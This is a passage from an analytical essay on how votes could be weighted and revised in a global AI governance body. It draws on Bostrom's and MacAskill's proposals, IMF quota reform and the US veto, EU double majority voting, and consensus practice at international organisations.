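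Bostrom says the numbers of votes are only illustrations, but share classes can give some shareholders far more control than ownership. In a company with a million Class A shares and no Class B shares, the holders of 1,001 Class C shares would have just over half of the votes and about 0.1% of the ownership. Limiting the shares a country can hold would not by itself limit its votes, so the company would need a separate limit on votes.

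Bostrom defends the model by comparing it with a project that the United States owns and runs alone. Such a project would exclude 95.8% of the world's population. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, if everyone has the same amount, to almost 1, if one person has everything. He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's ownership of shares. It would be 0.96 for an American project in which all Americans had equal influence and nobody else had any.

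This suggests only that widely held shares could be slightly less unequal than American control. It also assumes that every share carries the same number of votes, which Bostrom's own example does not. Class C shares held by a few founders could make votes much more unequal than ownership. The comparison also leaves out other ways of sharing control between countries. Bostrom accepts that a UN-run project would be more inclusive, but doubts that the governments and investors with power today would support or fund it.

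He concedes that people in poorer countries would each have very little influence. Governments, charities or religious organisations could buy shares on their behalf, if they could find the money. He argues that the realistic alternatives, such as a private company or an American national project, might leave the same people with even less. This is a reasonable reply to anyone who wants to keep the present system, but a weaker one to supporters of a rule such as the EU's double majority, which counts a poor country's population without requiring the country to pay.

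Bostrom's model would be quicker to set up than an Intelsat for AGI, because it uses existing company law and needs no treaty or government funding. Wealthy investors in many countries would also have a personal interest in stopping the American government from seizing the company. But he thinks governments might see a joint public project as more legitimate, and might prefer one whose profits the United States could not tax.

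### Objections to buying votes over AI

Under both models, a state or a person can gain votes by paying for them. MacAskill limits this fairly tightly. A country that bought all 23 points on sale would have less than half as many votes as the United States. If all the equity carried votes, it would also need at least 10.4 more points to block a major decision. Under Bostrom's model, the main limits are the cap on each country and the willingness of other shareholders to sell.

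The objection to the IMF's weights also applies to weighting votes by shares. Shareholders risk their money, which is a reason to let them decide how the company spends it, but most of the people who would be affected by the company's alignment target own no shares.

Owners can also have a financial interest in choosing the wrong values. For example, a clause that makes AI systems encourage lonely users to spend more time with other people might reduce sales. Governments that own the project would face the same temptation as private investors, although they also have to answer for harm to their own citizens. Bostrom suggests that the company could be a public benefit corporation, an American legal form that gives directors more freedom to put a social purpose ahead of profit. That would let directors adopt such a clause, but shareholders who disliked it could still try to replace them.

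Bostrom notes that the fund managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street control about 25% of the votes in the large American companies in the S&P 500, and he compares this to voters delegating power to politicians. The comparison is strained, because savers usually choose a fund for its cost and returns, and few would know how it had voted on an AI constitution.

Allocating votes by ownership would also reward early investors. Anyone who thinks the founders and first backers of AI companies have made the world less safe by speeding up AI development will object to giving them extra control over its future. Bostrom's model could make their advantage permanent if they used their profits to buy more shares. The Intelsat model avoids this at least among governments, because MacAskill fixes the founding governments' percentages in advance.

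Foreign shareholders would also worry that the American government could forbid a product or impose its own rules regardless of their wishes, because the company would be subject to American law. Bostrom expects that promises to respect property rights would be more reliable than a new treaty organisation, and suggests adding legal protections, data centres abroad and remote switches controlled by several countries. But these would mainly protect investors against seizure of the company. A foreign government with 20% of the votes would still have no vote on the American regulations the company had to obey.

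Bostrom leaves much of the question of values to governments. He says ownership is only half of the picture, and the other half is the rules that states set for AI, ideally within an international framework. Governments would have to agree on that framework, and if they could not reach consensus, they would need a way to count their votes, which share ownership does not provide.

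## Revising the weights as the world changes

Any voting weights governments chose for a global AI body would start to go out of date immediately, because populations and economies grow at different speeds and computing capacity can shift between countries within a couple of years. The members who vote on a revision are usually the ones whose votes are at stake, so a state that would lose votes has good reason to delay the change and may have enough votes to do so.

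The IMF has long had trouble keeping its voting weights up to date. Its treaty requires a general review of quotas at least every five years, but the United States can veto any change to them.

### The 2010 reform and the US Congress

In December 2010 the IMF's governors agreed to double total quotas and shift about six percentage points of quota share to underrepresented economies, mostly emerging ones. The change would raise China's share of the votes from about 3.8% to 6.1%. The American government had helped to negotiate the deal and voted for it. But a member's quota rises only after that member formally consents, which in the United States requires an act of Congress.

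Congress could hold up the increase for everyone else because the governors had made it conditional on amendments to the IMF's treaty, including one that changed how members choose the Executive Board. The governors had set the consent threshold for the increase at 70% of quotas, which the other members could reach without the United States. But an amendment needs 85% of the votes, so the condition in effect raised the threshold to that level, according to a footnote in the IMF's *Sixteenth General Review of Quotas* (2023).

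In 2014 the US Senate dropped the IMF quota reform from an aid package for Ukraine. Congress approved it in December 2015, and the new quotas took effect in January 2016, more than five years after the governors' vote. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank opened in Beijing the same month. China has about 26% of its votes, enough to block decisions that need 75%. China had other reasons to found the bank, but a state can start a new organisation if it can't get a larger share in an existing one.

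The Obama administration supported the reform throughout, so in practice the veto belonged to Congress. In a global AI body, too, a government could vote for new weights and then fail to get its own parliament to accept them.

### The 2023 increase

The next review ended in 2020 with no increase. The Bretton Woods Project (2023), a British group that monitors the IMF and the World Bank, says the United States blocked one. In the following review, governments could not agree on a new formula or on how far to shift the shares, so they left them unchanged. In December 2023 the governors approved a 50% increase for every member, which would raise total quotas from about 477 billion SDRs to 715.7 billion. Voting shares would also stay the same, because basic votes are a fixed percentage of total votes. Malay Mail (2023) reported that China had wanted the increase to come with a realignment of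 shares.

Governors with 92.86% of the votes supported the increase. The United States must have been among them, since all the other members together have only 83.5%. But the increase also needs written consent from members with 85% of the quotas. The IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025) lists 132 members, with 72.78% of the quotas, that had consented by 29 October 2025. They include China, India, Japan and Brazil, but not the United States or Italy. If every remaining member except the United States had consented, the total would have reached only 82.6%. American consent alone would have raised it from 72.78% to 90.2%.

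The original deadline for consent was November 2024, and the Executive Board has extended it six months at a time. In May 2026 it extended the deadline to 15 November 2026, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026). The Board can extend it again by a simple majority of the votes cast, so a missed deadline does not end the reform.

In April, *US Treasury's Bessent repeats calls for IMF and World Bank to drop climate plans* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reported that the IMF's managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, was optimistic about getting Congress's approval. In October the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he was still working to secure it. But he also said that the IMF had enough resources (*Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions*, 2026), which gives a reluctant Congress little reason to hurry.

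### The argument over the next shares

The increase will not narrow the gap between votes and economic size, even if Congress approves it. China's share of the votes is about a third of its share of world GDP, whether GDP is measured at market exchange rates or at purchasing power parity. The United States' share of the votes is slightly above its share of world GDP at purchasing power parity and far below it at market rates.

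Governments can call for a new IMF formula in almost the same words and still disagree about what it should measure. In October 2026 Bessent said that any realignment should reflect "members' relative position in the world economy" and follow a new formula, IANS reported. The finance ministers of the BRICS countries, a group that includes Brazil, Russia, India and China, had asked for much the same thing in Rio de Janeiro in 2025, but they wanted the formula to take account of purchasing power, according to TRT World's *BRICS finance ministers make unified proposal for IMF reforms*. A formula based on market exchange rates would probably raise the American share, while one based on purchasing power could end the American veto. Agreeing to write a new formula therefore commits governments to little, and the old shares stay in place while they argue.

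The governors had asked for possible approaches to realignment by June 2025. Ministers then postponed this to spring 2026 and settled for a set of principles (Bretton Woods Project, 2025). The IMF (2026) published the results in April as the Diriyah Guiding Principles. They include narrowing gaps in representation but also "avoiding excessive change" in any member's share in a single review, with no definition of "excessive". The last principle is that all members should carry out agreed reforms "in a timely manner". The G-24 (2026), a group of developing countries, welcomed the principles and urged members to complete the 2023 increase. The treaty's deadline for the next review had passed in December 2025.

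China's central bank governor, Pan Gongsheng, asked in October 2025 for a meaningful realignment as early as possible, according to the People's Bank of China's *Governor Pan Gongsheng Attended the 52nd Meeting*. A year later he asked for firm deadlines, according to Pogled.info.

Brazil supports the 2023 increase and wants the next review to redistribute votes. *Para FMI, Brasil e Índia não precisam de empréstimos* (2026) attributes the deadlock to powerful members that will not give up votes, and notes that Japan still has slightly more votes than China. Japan can reply that it provides 18.4% of the IMF's standing credit lines, while China provides 8.7%. If votes are supposed to reward lending, Japan's share looks less strange than it does when judged by the size of its economy.

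### The World Bank's five-yearly reviews

The World Bank has a formula for voting shares, which its governors endorsed in 2016. It gives 80% of the weight to GDP and 20% to contributions to IDA, the arm that helps the poorest countries. The Bank is supposed to review its shareholdings every five years. Reviews were due in 2020 and 2025, but China's share is still far below what the formula indicates. The last large shift came with a capital increase in 2018, which raised China's share from about 4.5% to about 6%.

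The formula guides negotiations but doesn't decide them. When the Bank issues new capital, its treaty normally entitles every member to buy enough shares to keep its existing percentage. China's percentage can rise only if other governments give up some of their entitlement, and they don't have to, even when a review precisely measures the gap between China's current share and the share the formula gives it.

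### New figures every January in the EU

The EU Council updates its weights much more easily. Each year it replaces the population figures by amending its own rules of procedure, which takes a simple majority and no ratification by national parliaments. When the United Kingdom left in 2020, Germany's share rose from about 16% to 18.5% without any negotiation over weights. Germany's share has since fallen from 18.8% on the 2023 figures to 18.5% on the 2026 figures, largely because a census found about 1.4 million fewer people than German statisticians had estimated.

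Under the EU Council's old system of fixed votes, population changes had no effect on voting weights. France and Germany had equal votes from 1958 until 2014, although reunification in 1990 added about 16 million people to Germany.

However, only the population figures change automatically. The thresholds are in the treaty, and the present ones took from 1995 to 2014 to negotiate and bring into force. That long negotiation settled what to count, so the EU does not have to repeat it each time the figures change.

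The system also depends on statistics that governments trust. A global AI body would have to update population figures for countries such as the Democratic Republic of Congo, which held its last full census in 1984. It could use the UN's estimates, but governments would care much more about them once they affected votes.

### The case for fixing the weights

William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar argue for the opposite approach in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026). Their conclusions, which they describe as weakly held, concern a coalition of democratic countries building AGI together. If AGI quickly led to superintelligence, they argue, such a project might become a world government in practice, because nobody outside it could stop it. Its board would also control the AI constitution. Votes on the board would then be worth far more than votes in any existing organisation, and governments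 would try very hard to gain more of them.

If each country's votes were proportional to its population, a government could gain votes by adding people. AGI might make this possible very quickly, through digital citizens or through artificial wombs and robots that raise children. The fastest-growing country could then take control. MacAskill and Hadshar therefore propose fixed voting weights.

The numbers are large, but software is easy to copy. Under the EU's rule applied to the whole world, the United States would need about 4.2 billion people, 12 times its present population, to exceed 35% of the world's population by itself, and it would still need three other states to block a proposal. Square-root weights would slow such a race but not prevent it.

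MacAskill and Hadshar also reject equal votes for each state, arguing that around 100 small countries would have at least 100 times as many votes per person as the United States. Based on UN population figures, the number is a little over 60, which hardly weakens their argument.

A treaty could deal with much of this danger without freezing the weights. It could count only human residents, which would exclude digital citizens, and only adults, which would give other members about 18 years' warning of a baby boom. But digital minds would then have no votes even if they turned out to matter morally, as MacAskill and Hadshar think they might. Their argument also applies to weights based on GDP or computing capacity, and may be stronger there, because a country that controlled AGI could probably multiply its output or data centres sooner than its population. No definition of a resident would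 prevent that.

Ordinary population growth would eventually make fixed weights very disproportionate. In 1950 the United Kingdom had about 50 million people and Nigeria about 37 million. If the UN had fixed votes by population then, the United Kingdom would still have more votes than Nigeria, which now has more than three times as many people.

One proposal is to make the arrangement temporary, with a binding agreement to renegotiate it after a certain number of years, as Intelsat's founders did. Its proponents expect governments to design better rules after AGI, with help from AI systems. But they want fixed weights in case the project becomes too powerful for outsiders to stop. If that happened, outsiders could not make it keep its promise to renegotiate either. The founders would have to enforce the deadline against each other, and those that benefited most from the temporary weights would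 have the least reason to help.

### What the remedies would have done at the IMF

The table applies several remedies to the IMF's 2025 voting shares. In the rows that use GDP, members also receive basic votes on the present scale.

| Change to the rule | US share of votes | China's share | Who could block an 85% decision alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 6.1% | United States |
| Votes follow GDP at market rates every year | about 25% | about 16% | United States and China |
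| Votes follow GDP at purchasing power parity every year | 14.0% | 18.6% | China |
| The same, but a share can move by only one point per five-year review (after two reviews) | 14.5% | 8.1% | Nobody |
| No member can have more than 14% | 14.0% | 6.3% | Nobody |
| The 2023 increase applies to the 132 members that had consented by October 2025 | 12.1% | 6.7% | Nobody |
| The weights expire and votes become equal | 0.5% | 0.5% | Nobody |

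Automatic updating would have given China a much larger share without Congress having to act. But whether the United States kept its veto would have depended on how GDP was measured, so governments would have fought just as hard over the measure at the start. The IMF would also have had to separate votes from quotas, because it can't make members pay in more money every time their economies grow.

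A global AI body without subscriptions would not have that problem, but automatic updating could change its weights quickly. If votes followed computing capacity and China's capacity tripled while everyone else's doubled, China's share would rise from 15% to 21%, giving it a secure veto over decisions that need an 85% majority.

A limit on how far any share can move would prevent such jumps. But with a limit of one point per review, China would need 13 reviews, or 65 years, to reach the 18.6% share implied by its purchasing power. At the pace of the 2010 reform, which gave it about 2.3 points, it would need six reviews, or about 30 years. An AI body that wanted a limit would probably have to adjust shares every year instead of every five.

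A cap on any one member's votes would have removed the American veto immediately, but it would have spread the surplus votes over 190 other members, so China would have gained almost nothing.

The effect of an expiry date depends on what happens if members can't agree on a replacement. The IMF has deadlines for its reviews, but the old shares continue if a review fails, so the favoured members lose nothing by delaying. If votes had become equal instead, the United States would have had to compromise quickly or leave. For AI, a default that dissolved the body would suit the country with the strongest companies, which could carry on without the body. Equal votes would put more pressure on that country, but it would be unlikely to sign a treaty with that default.

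Lowering the threshold could mean two changes at the IMF. One is to require less consent before an agreed increase takes effect. If 70% of quotas had been enough in 2023, and the IMF had set no other conditions, the increase would have applied to the members that had consented by October 2025, and the United States would have lost its veto until it joined them. Congress would have had a strong reason to act. But the governors' resolution needed 85% of the votes, and the American government would hardly have supported one with that term.

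The other change is to lower the threshold for the governors' vote. At 70%, the United States could not block a realignment alone, but it could with the EU countries, because together they hold 42% of the votes. Even under a simple majority, the 13 rich countries described earlier could block one with their 50.5%. Some of them might gain from a realignment, so they would not necessarily vote together. But the World Bank's experience suggests that a lower threshold may not be enough. The United States has no veto over capital increases at the Bank's main lending arm, yet China's share there is still below what the formula would give it.

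A low threshold is also dangerous when one member holds about half the votes. In the proposed AGI project where the United States would have 52% of the equity, a simple-majority rule could let it rewrite the weights in its own favour. Governments could avoid both problems by giving every state one vote on revisions, whatever its weight on other decisions. At the IMF that would probably have realigned voting shares years ago, but the members that lost votes would still have had to decide whether to keep lending to the Fund.

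## Checking how the rules behave when votes are rarely taken

The calculations so far assume that every decision is put to a vote, but most international organisations seldom vote. Governments spent years negotiating the voting weights on the IMF's Executive Board, yet the Board settles most matters by discussion, after which the chair announces what the meeting has decided. A global AI body would probably work similarly, so its designers need to know whether weights and thresholds still affect results when no vote is taken.

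### How often governments vote

In 2008 the IMF Independent Evaluation Office wrote that the Board "very seldom" takes a formal vote. The Board covered about 360 topics a year in 2007 and 2008, according to *IMF Governance Reform and the Board's Effectiveness*. No yearly tally of formal votes seems to exist for the IMF or the World Bank, so the evidence that votes are rare comes mostly from insiders and a few known exceptions.

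Leo Van Houtven, a former IMF Secretary, describes one exception in a 2002 IMF booklet. In February 1995 several Western European directors abstained on a loan to Mexico, which the Board approved. In May 2025 India, which opposed more lending to Pakistan, abstained, and the Board again approved the lending. Eastern Mirror (2025) reported that directors can only vote yes or abstain, but Van Houtven writes that any director may record an objection.

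Votes are more common on decisions that need a 70% or 85% majority. Van Houtven says the Board ends its discussion of these decisions, and of the administrative budget, with a straight vote. The IMF's *Allocation of Special Drawing Rights for the Eleventh Basic Period* (2021) records that the Secretary collected the governors' votes when the IMF created new SDRs in 2021. Under the *By-Laws of the International Monetary Fund*, any governor can also insist on a formal vote at a governors' meeting.

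| Body | Formal rule | Usual practice |
|---|---|---|
| IMF Executive Board | Weighted votes | Votes on special majorities and the budget, rarely on loans or policy |
| IMF ministerial committee | None | Consensus, or no joint statement |
| World Bank | Weighted votes | Formal votes are rare |
| World Trade Organization | One state, one vote | Votes almost never happen |
| UN General Assembly | One state, one vote | About three-quarters of resolutions pass without a vote |
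| EU Council | Double majority for most laws | Ministers vote on every law, usually without opposition |

The General Assembly figure comes from Payton's *Consensus Procedures in International Organizations* (2010). The EU Council is the easiest of these bodies to check, because it publishes how each government voted on every law it adopts. Most laws pass with every government in favour, as the AI Act did, although a qualified majority would be enough. The published votes show little of any earlier opposition, because the government chairing the Council uses ambassadors' indications to judge whether a text is ready.

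### Bargaining in the shadow of a vote

Payton argues that governments bargain in "the shadow of the vote". Each side works out who would win if the chair called a vote. Opponents who would lose gain nothing by forcing one, so they agree in return for changes to the text. Opponents who could block the proposal can demand much more. The minutes may record a consensus in both cases, though the texts will differ.

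In the invented five-state body, Arden opposes the amendment that would make AI systems obey local law. If each state has one vote and a simple majority decides, the three supporters can pass the amendment, and Arden can hope at most for an exception or softer wording. If the body weights votes by population, Arden holds 60% of the votes, and the others have to write a text that Arden accepts.

The IMF builds this calculation into its procedure. The chair normally identifies the "sense of the meeting" instead of calling a vote. The IMF's *Qualifiers Used in Summings Up of Executive Board Meetings* (2017) defines this as a position supported by directors with enough votes to carry the question. Chelsky's *Summarizing the Views of the IMF Executive Board* traces the term to 1947. In January the Board used "consensus" to mean the position of a majority but not all directors, and by May it had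 changed the term to "sense of the meeting". In practice the chair looks for a position with a much larger majority behind it, ideally one that nearly every director can accept.

The chair also has to interpret silence. In a summary of the discussion, a director who says nothing counts as agreeing with the IMF's staff, whereas in a formal vote that needs a simple majority, silence counts as an abstention. Staff draft the summary before the meeting, assuming that directors will mostly agree with them, and revise it as directors speak. Chelsky judged that the process worked well overall but that the summaries reported minority views inconsistently. A global AI body that recorded its decisions this way would give its staff considerable influence over how developers understood a disputed clause.

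The IMF's summaries describe support in words with fixed meanings. "Some" directors are five or six, "many" are 10 to 15, and "most" are 15 or more. These words refer to numbers of directors, but the result depends on votes. In May 2002, according to Van Houtven's figures, the American director and the eight from Western Europe held 53.5% of the votes. The other 15 directors would have been "most" of the Board but would still have lost a simple majority vote. The IMF tells the chair to keep this in mind when summing up.

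Van Houtven's cases suggest that the required majority matters at the IMF even when votes are rarely taken. Under plain consensus, a determined minority could stop any decision, whatever the required majority. But the Western Europeans who abstained on Mexico could not stop a loan that needed only a simple majority. In 2000 the developing countries defeated a G7 proposal on the interest rate for IMF loans that needed 70% of the votes. In 1994 they had blocked a plan by the large industrial countries to create SDRs only for new members, which needed 85%. The G7 held close to half of the votes, so under a simple majority it would have needed few allies in either case. Three episodes chosen by one insider are weak evidence, but Blake and Payton (2015), in *Balancing design objectives*, cite similar evidence from the Inter-American Development Bank, which decides mostly by consensus but has withdrawn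 loan proposals that would have lost a vote.

The IMF's ministerial committee has the same 24 groups of countries as the Board had until recently, but it takes no votes (IMF, *Governance Structure*). In October 2024 it failed for the sixth time to agree a joint communiqué, and its chair issued a statement instead (Bretton Woods Project, *IMFC chair’s statement analysis Annual Meetings 2024*, 2024). GlobalCapital's *A new ministerial council could unlock IMF paralysis, experts argue* reports a proposal to turn the committee into a council with decision-making power, partly to press members to cooperate. The committee is an imperfect comparison for the Board because it only gives advice and its members lose little when they fail to agree.

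Many developing countries opposed an earlier version of that council. Van Houtven writes that they expected ministers from rich countries to have no patience for consensus and to settle matters by voting. Their fear was reasonable, because the possibility of a vote helps whoever would win it. A weighted rule can therefore favour large members even if no vote is ever held. This may also explain why organisations with weighted votes so often adopt consensus procedures. Payton argues that the states that would be outvoted ask for these procedures.

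### Influence outside the count

Governments can also settle a matter before it reaches the body that is supposed to decide it. Mountford (2008), in *The Historical Development of IMF Governance*, describes how the Group of Ten industrial countries agreed in the 1960s to lend the IMF extra money for large loans. Any loan that used this money needed approval from both the Board and the Group of Ten's ministers. Developing countries called this a "double lock" and resented it. The states where the leading AI companies are based could gain similar control over an alignment target by agreeing a text with the companies first. The other members could reject that text but could not make the companies adopt a different one.

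The political scientist Randall Stone studied IMF loans to African governments in the 1990s. The IMF usually suspended payments when a government broke the conditions of its loan, but it was more lenient with countries that had close ties to rich donors such as the United States and France. Stone measured these ties using indicators such as aid and voting at the UN. Countries that receive a lot of aid may differ in other ways too, but they have too few votes at the IMF for their own voting power to explain the leniency. Stone argues more broadly that the IMF follows its formal rules in ordinary times, but that the United States intervenes informally when its important interests are at stake, and other members accept this to keep it in the organisation.

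Research on the Board's records finds influence inside the meetings as well. Forster, Honig and Kentikelenis (2025), in *Formal governance matters*, collected every comment that directors made in 3,111 discussions of developing countries between 1995 and 2015. Comments by the American, German, Japanese, French and British directors followed their countries' trade and aid interests, and these directors often referred to each other. When they called for a country to open its markets, its later loans tended to carry more market-opening conditions. The comments may have caused the conditions, or the directors and the staff may have reacted to the same economic problems. In *Board games*, Forster, Kentikelenis and Seabrooke describe how directors with clear preferences exert influence, for example by leading a debate themselves or by coordinating with allies and endorsing what they say.

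A lack of recorded dissent is poor evidence of agreement. Breen's *Whose Voice Counts?* analysed 34,162 statements from 2,510 of the IMF's regular reviews of members' economies between 1997 and 2019. Objections were more common when a country's policies were further from those of the G7, and they concentrated on large economies and on subjects that affect other countries, such as exchange rates. Directors seldom objected on structural reforms, which mostly affect the country under review. If a global AI body followed this pattern, its minutes would show disputes over the clauses that matter to large states and very little about the rest.

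### What Washington asked the IMF for

In April 2025 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, accused the IMF of "mission creep" on climate, gender and social issues. A year later he said, "I think we are very aligned now". GZERO Media lists several changes between and after those statements, and the evidence of American influence is stronger for some than for others.

| Subject | On the record | Reported or inferred |
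|---|---|---|
| Climate and gender | The IMF decided to merge its climate and gender units into a broader department, and the US Treasury welcomed this in October 2026 | American pressure caused the merger; some members felt they should avoid discussing climate |
| Second-highest post | The IMF appointed Daniel Katz, Bessent's former chief of staff, in 2025 | The appointment has changed the IMF's policies |
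| Chief economist | The IMF chose Silvana Tenreyro in autumn 2026 | It dropped another candidate, Ricardo Reis, because he had criticised American tariffs |
| China | The IMF's 2025 review urged China to rely more on domestic consumption, and the IMF confirmed that it was responding to American calls for rebalancing | The IMF would otherwise have been milder |
| Argentina | The IMF agreed to lend $20 billion in 2025 | American urging was decisive |

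The inferences vary in strength. Tenreyro had also criticised the tariffs, which weakens the claim that the IMF excluded critics, although GZERO Media says she seemed less confrontational. The IMF had for years been urging China to consume more. Its second-highest post has long gone to an American, so Katz's closeness to Bessent is more telling than his nationality. The merger of the units is the clearest case, because Bessent had publicly asked the IMF to do less on those subjects.

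These changes probably happened because the IMF's management wanted to keep the United States, its largest shareholder, content, particularly while the 2023 quota increase was waiting for approval from Congress. The American veto cannot explain any of them by itself, because a veto only stops decisions and none of these changes needed 85% of the votes. A global AI body would have the same incentive to please a few governments if it depended on them for money, computing capacity or access to models.

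### Which organisations choose which rule

Blake and Payton collected the original voting rules of 266 organisations founded between 1944 and 2005, about 80% of those that met their definition. They recorded the rule that each organisation's highest body used for ordinary decisions. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature of an organisation changed its chance of having a particular rule, holding the other features constant.

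| Feature | Rule that becomes more likely | Change in its probability |
|---|---|---|
| Bank or fund | Weighted votes | +76 percentage points |
| Organisation for a single commodity, such as oil | Weighted votes | +30 |
| A major power among the founders | Weighted votes | +8 |
| Security organisation | Unanimity | +48 |
| Other economic organisation | Unanimity | +36 |

The number of founders also had a large effect. For organisations without any of these features, the modelled chance of unanimity is about 50% with five founders, 25% with 15 and almost zero with more than 40. Above 40 founders, the chance of equal votes with some form of majority rule is over 90%. The founders' level of democracy had no significant effect.

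The forecast for a global AI body depends on what governments think it is for. With 60 founders and no money to lend, it would resemble the UN agencies that give members equal votes and decide by majority. If governments saw it as a security organisation, they would be much more likely to insist on vetoes. A jointly owned AGI project would have capital and shareholders, like a bank, so weighted votes would be the obvious precedent. The data don't show which rule works best, because Blake and Payton recorded what founders chose but not how well it worked. They also recorded only one rule for each organisation, although many use several.

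*Voting Rules in International Organizations* (Posner and Sykes, 2014) weighs the difficulty of reaching a decision against the risk of being outvoted. Its theory predicts stricter voting thresholds where members' interests differ more, as they would over AI values. Yet large organisations, which usually have the most varied members, rarely choose unanimity. A larger membership increases both the difficulty and the risk, and founders seem to worry more about deadlock as membership grows.

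Posner and Sykes think that existing rules are unsatisfactory mainly because good rules are hard to design, and only partly because of power politics. They suggest quadratic voting, in which a member pays the square of the number of votes it casts, so five votes cost 25 and ten cost 100. Members can then show how much they care about a question, but each extra vote costs more than the last. If a global AI body gave every state 100 credits, a state could cast ten votes on a clause about religion, or five votes on each of four clauses. Posner and Sykes doubt that governments will adopt the system soon. A version that used money would face objections to buying votes on AI, and a version that used credits would still need a rule for how many India and Tuvalu each get.

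Evidence about how well the rules work is weaker. Forethought summarises a 2022 survey by Panke, Polat and Hohlstein of people who work at international organisations. Respondents rated organisations that decide by consensus as worse at solving problems. They gave higher ratings, for both legitimacy and problem-solving, to regional organisations and to those where diplomats argue over the merits of a proposal. The survey measured opinions, and organisations may adopt consensus because their problems are harder. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a text everyone accepts will be useful.

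### What stands when no text passes

When members bargain without voting, each compares the proposal with what it gets if the talks fail. An IMF borrower that fails to win approval gets no loan, so it has strong reasons to compromise, unlike members that gain from a stalled quota review.

If no AI constitution passed, the developers' own documents would stand, and they matter more under some thresholds than others. Suppose the five invented states place each possible clause on a scale from 0 (AI systems ignore local restrictions on speech) to 10 (they obey all of them). Arden prefers 1, Estin 5, Corva 7, Dunmar 8 and Brell 9. Each state has one vote and supports whichever text is closer to its own position. States can keep proposing amendments until none can pass.

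| Votes needed | Final text if the developer's text is at 2 | Final text if an interim text is at 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 of 5 | Between 5 and just under 8, depending on who drafts | 8 |
| 5 of 5 | 2 | 8 |

Under a simple majority, the starting text makes no difference, because the state in the middle gets its way. Under unanimity, the starting text always survives, since Arden blocks any move up from 2 and Brell and Dunmar block any move down from 8. Whoever writes the starting text therefore has more influence as the threshold rises, and has the most in a body that works by strict consensus.

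If the default is the developer's text, an employee of the company writes it. The company can also rewrite that text while governments argue, whereas no government can change an IMF quota on its own. The opposite default, a ban on new releases until the body agrees, would put pressure on the company's government but help states that want to hold a rival back.

As a compromise, the body's staff could draft an interim text. Governments could adopt it by a simple majority with an expiry date, and require a higher threshold for the permanent text. They would still have to choose the drafters, and the table suggests that this choice could matter more than the vote weights.

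A treaty that allows a vote only after consensus has failed, as WAICO's does, would also have to specify who declares the failure. According to Payton, delegates to the UN conference on the law of the sea, which began in the 1970s, voted on the text only after a two-thirds majority had voted that all efforts at consensus were exhausted.

### Whether outvoted states would comply

The EU can outvote a government because EU courts can fine one that ignores the law. A global AI body would probably have no such court. Maggi and Morelli's *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* models organisations in this position. A government obeys a decision it dislikes only if the gain from breaking it now is smaller than the value of the cooperation it would lose later. In the simplest version of this idea, it complies if

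gain from breaking the decision ≤ yearly value of cooperation × d ÷ (1 − d)

where d is how much the government values next year's benefits compared with this year's. Suppose cooperation is worth 1 a year and breaking the decision brings a single gain of 10. A government with d = 0.9 values future cooperation at 9 and breaks the decision. One with d = 0.95 values it at 19 and complies. In Maggi and Morelli's model, unanimity is the best rule under a wide range of conditions, since no government has to carry out a decision it voted against.

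AI makes the condition harder to meet. A country could gain a lot by breaking a decision if that let its companies move ahead of their rivals, and it could lose little if it expected to need its partners less afterwards. Other governments might not notice for some time, because a company could publish the agreed text and train its models on something slightly different.

Only the few governments with leading developers to regulate would face this choice in full. An outvoted state without such developers could ban their AI systems or block some of the answers, but it could not change how the companies trained the systems. That supports the earlier case for protecting the governments that regulate these companies, though small states might then comply less willingly. Blake and Payton expect compliance to be weakest under weighted votes, where small members rarely influence decisions, unless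 the large members can pressure them to comply.

Weighted votes and vetoes can persuade an important state to join. When bauxite-producing countries formed an association, the other founders accepted unanimity to secure the membership of Australia, the only developed country in the group. Blake and Payton's results for banks and commodity organisations suggest that founders often make such concessions to members they cannot do without.

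Voting rights are less reliable at keeping a state in an organisation. The 66 bodies that GZERO Media says the United States left include the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science. Forethought lists the panel among the organisations that decide by unanimity, so the United States could have blocked its reports, but it left anyway. It has stayed in the UN General Assembly, where it cannot block anything, although it has cut its funding to the UN.

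The IMF also gives the United States a way to direct large loans to its allies and to press China on trade. For a global AI body, the nearest equivalent would probably be a credible check on Chinese developers, in exchange for accepting the same check on American ones. Without that check, even a veto might not keep the United States in.

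## Testing one AI decision under every rule

Ten governments form a global AI body and vote on one clause for its alignment target. The clause requires an AI system to follow the law of the country where the user is, even where that law conflicts with an agreed list of rights. The members are India, China, the United States, Indonesia, Nigeria, Brazil, Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom and South Africa.

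The countries' populations and IMF votes are real, but their voting positions are invented for the arithmetic. The positions don't predict how any of these governments would vote, and some look unlikely. The United States and Germany might well prefer the opposite clause, under which the list of rights comes first.

The table shows what each rule counts and each member's share of the ten-member total. The 2026 populations of the eight largest members come from Worldometer, and UN projections put the United Kingdom at about 70 million and South Africa at about 65 million. The IMF votes are as of 30 April 2025 and come from the voting power appendix to the IMF's 2025 annual report.

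| Member | Population (millions) | Share | Square root of population | Share | IMF votes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,477 | 34.2% | 38,400 | 21.5% | 132,596 | 5.8% |
| China | 1,413 | 32.7% | 37,600 | 21.1% | 306,281 | 13.5% |
| United States | 349 | 8.1% | 18,700 | 10.5% | 831,394 | 36.6% |
| Indonesia | 288 | 6.7% | 17,000 | 9.5% | 47,936 | 2.1% |
| Nigeria | 242 | 5.6% | 15,600 | 8.7% | 25,997 | 1.1% |
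| Brazil | 214 | 4.9% | 14,600 | 8.2% | 111,872 | 4.9% |
| Japan | 122 | 2.8% | 11,100 | 6.2% | 309,657 | 13.7% |
| Germany | 84 | 1.9% | 9,100 | 5.1% | 267,796 | 11.8% |
| United Kingdom | 70 | 1.6% | 8,400 | 4.7% | 203,003 | 8.9% |
| South Africa | 65 | 1.5% | 8,100 | 4.5% | 31,964 | 1.4% |
| Total | 4,324 | 100% | 178,500 | 100% | 2,268,496 | 100% |

India has more than four times as many people as the United States but less than a sixth as many IMF votes. The pending IMF quota increase would hardly change the last column, because it raises every quota by 50%.

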